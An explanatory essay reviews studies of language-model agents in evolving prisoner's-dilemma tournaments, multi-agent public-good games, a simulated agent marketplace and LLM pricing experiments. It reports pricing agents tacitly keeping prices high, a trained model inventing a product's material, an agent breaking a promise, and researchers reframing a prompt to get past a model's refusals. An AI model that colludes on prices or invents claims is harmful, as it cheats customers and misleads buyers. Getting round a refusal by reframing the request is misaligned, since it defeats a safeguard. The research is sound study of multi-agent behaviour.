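For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models and ten simple programs played the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

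Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of 12 strategies and ran for five phases. In each phase, all 24 agents played one another, and the higher-scoring strategies received more copies in the next phase. The language models received a prompt with the chance that a match would end after each round and an instruction to maximize their total score.

That chance determines whether cooperation pays. One of the simple programs, Grim Trigger, cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Ignoring the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, an agent can expect these scores against it:

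| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to these incentives, cooperating in 85 percent of moves when the chance of the match ending was 10 percent but in only 2 percent when the chance was 75 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88 percent of moves in the long matches and 96 percent in the short ones. In the short matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. The only other survivor was a program that opens with a defection and then copies its opponent's last move.

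This is the clearest case in which the winner behaved more like an optimizer. Maximizing total score predicts Gemini's behavior in both the long and the short matches, whereas GPT-4o mini seems to have followed a habit. But selection also lowered the population's total score, because two defectors get 2 points between them each round, compared with 6 for two cooperators.

GPT-4o mini's habit did not hurt it in the long matches, where it gained a copy while Gemini stayed at 2. The biggest winner there was a simple program that estimates which strategy its opponent is using and chooses the best reply. It was the most explicit optimizer in the tournament and grew from 2 copies to 7, but it died out in the short matches. When the tournament used older language models, two programs with fixed rules outperformed it in the long matches. Calculating the best reply was therefore an advantage in some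 populations but not in others.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the small population hides modest differences between strategies. Because they rounded to whole agents, a strategy with two copies had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third. This may be why no strategy gained or lost a copy in one of the tournaments with a 25 percent chance of ending.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for the same game, then turned these into programs. In a population of 12, every player met every other for 1,000 rounds. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude remained. The researchers ran each selection experiment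 100 times.

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over the population in only 13 to 19 percent of the runs that began with equal numbers of each attitude. If all the strategies were equally good, aggression would have taken over by luck in about a third of those runs. With the simplest prompt, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which averaged 1.55, but two cooperative strategies playing each other averaged 3.00 each.

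Aggressive strategies do better as they become more common, because cooperative strategies then meet fewer partners like themselves. If eight of the 12 players are aggressive, both kinds average about 1.94 points a round by these figures. From that starting point, aggressive strategies took over in 66 percent of runs, close to the 67 percent expected by chance. They also did better when random errors reversed one move in ten, perhaps because a deliberate defection could then look like an error. With these errors and equal starting numbers, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 16 to 28 percent of runs, still less often than expected by chance.

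*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reached a grimmer result. It simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Users compared their results with those of random peers and tended to copy the more successful ones. The cases covered groups of 4 or 64 and three games: contributing to a public good, preventing a shared disaster, and harvesting a resource that can run out. Each case ran 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table shows the results, where 0 percent welfare is the worst possible total and 100 percent is the best.

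| Game | Users choosing the group's good, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The payoffs explain much of the difference in the public-good game. Each dollar a member contributes becomes two, which the whole group shares equally. A contributor gets back 50 cents in a group of 4 but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then do so well that others copy them.

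Even moderate selection had this effect. A user with the lowest possible score who met a peer with the highest had only a 73 percent chance of copying that peer. But the results are sensitive to the strength of selection, and users in the simulation can switch models at no cost.

In the public-good game with large groups, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents made up 65 percent of the population, although a group consisting only of these agents earned almost the lowest possible total. Gemini's selfish agents cooperated enough to do well together but ended up as only 16 percent. In each of the other two games, the selfish agents that spread most came from the model whose selfish strategies had cooperated most often in separate four-player tests. GPT-5.4 Mini's reached 80 percent of the population in the shared-disaster game, and Claude Haiku 4.5's reached 38 percent in the shared-resource game. The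 most single-minded agents therefore didn't always win, but in all three games the behavior that spread was obedience to a selfish user. Selection acted on the user's choice of model and instruction, and no agent needed a goal of its own.

In all three copying studies, the researchers built in persistence, growth and elimination, kept the rules stable and described the process. They also supplied the variety from a fixed list of strategies or attitudes. Of the seven conditions, only advantage depended on the results.

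### Buyers, sellers and high prices

In all these games, the researchers decided what counted as success. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, leaves part of that decision to AI agents that shop on behalf of customers. These agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents sell. In the experiments, the buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

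If such agents did most of the world's shopping, competition would reward whatever persuades them. El and Zou point out that training on a simulated audience would then be realistic. Microsoft's experiment provides variety and measures advantage, but successful sellers don't multiply and unsuccessful ones aren't eliminated.

Sellers can also do well by not undercutting each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The agents were told to seek profit but weren't told to collude, and they couldn't talk to each other. They still kept prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which discusses a 2026 version of the study, explains that the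 result matters in practice because a firm can use a language model without training it for its market. Older pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors might be able to exploit them.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found similar behavior when agents chose how much of several products to sell. The agents divided up the market instead of competing for all of it.

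Suppose two shops buy a product for $1, sell it for $2 and have 50 customers a day each, so each earns $50 a day. If one cuts its price to $1.90 and attracts all 100 customers, it earns $90 that day. If the other responds and both end up charging $1.10, each earns $5 a day from then on. The first shop earns $40 more once and $45 less every day afterward. An agent that cares about long-term profit would keep the price at $2, but an agent with a simple habit of matching its rival would too, so we can't tell from high prices alone which kind of agent is setting them.

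Cooperation among competing agents isn't necessarily good for everyone else either. The two shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. In the vending-machine contest, Sol's customers paid a cent less per bottle because Sol broke its promise.

These experiments measure how profitable the pricing agents' behavior is, but more profitable agents don't multiply and less profitable ones aren't eliminated, so the high prices can't be a result of selection. If many firms bought agents built on the same model, the same prices could appear in many markets at once without any firm driving out another.

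### Markets with courts, reputations and customers who can leave

The copying experiments also select much more strongly than most markets do. Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's numbers by the square of its relative score, so before rounding, a strategy that scored 10 percent above average grew by 21 percent in a single phase. They chose this rule to speed up the results. Their tournaments are therefore useful for identifying which strategy has an advantage, but not for predicting whether a real market would select it or how long that would take.

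In the United States, competitors who agree by e-mail to fix prices commit a crime, and the e-mails are evidence. But it is generally legal for a firm to charge a high price because it expects its competitor to do the same. The law would therefore be much better at stopping the vending-machine agents in the Arena than the pricing agents that Fish and her colleagues studied, which did not communicate.

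Reputations could help cooperative agents. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each language model only the history of its current match, so Gemini could defect against one opponent without the next one knowing. If agents could find out how a potential partner had treated others and refuse to deal with defectors, cooperators could deal mostly with each other. Willis and his colleagues recommend reputations and communication channels for large groups of AI agents. Communication also makes it easier to form cartels, so a channel that helps agents avoid overfishing might also help them raise the price of fish.

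Customers in the sales experiment chose a pitch and never received the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might penalize invented claims. Such penalties would work less well for election messages, because voters can't reverse their choice soon after an election.

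Developers can also remove some behavior before competition begins. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when Willis and his colleagues, in their 2025 study, described the players as academic researchers. They changed the setting to commercial engineering, which solved the refusal problem but also removed one source of restraint from the experiment.

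Real markets can also make bad behavior more profitable than toy markets do. An agent with access to confidential data or a company's bank account has more ways to cheat than one that can only cooperate or defect, and the victims may never find out. Toy markets could therefore exaggerate or understate the advantage of ruthless agents. They are most informative about markets that resemble them, such as an online service where thousands of anonymous agents share limited capacity and nobody can identify the ones that take too much.

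The models' knowledge of game theory is a further problem. Even when Willis and his colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma, for example as a trade negotiation, the models seemed to recognize its structure and used familiar strategies. Their choices may therefore reflect what people have written about this game more than how the models would run a business.

To distinguish an optimizer from an agent with useful habits, researchers would have to put the survivors of one contest in an unfamiliar one with the same objective. An optimizer should adapt, as Gemini did when matches became shorter, while habits that had worked in the first contest might fail in the second. Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the length of matches between tournaments but started each tournament with a fresh population, so they tested how Gemini responds to different incentives, but not whether selection under one set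 of rules produces agents that maximize under another.
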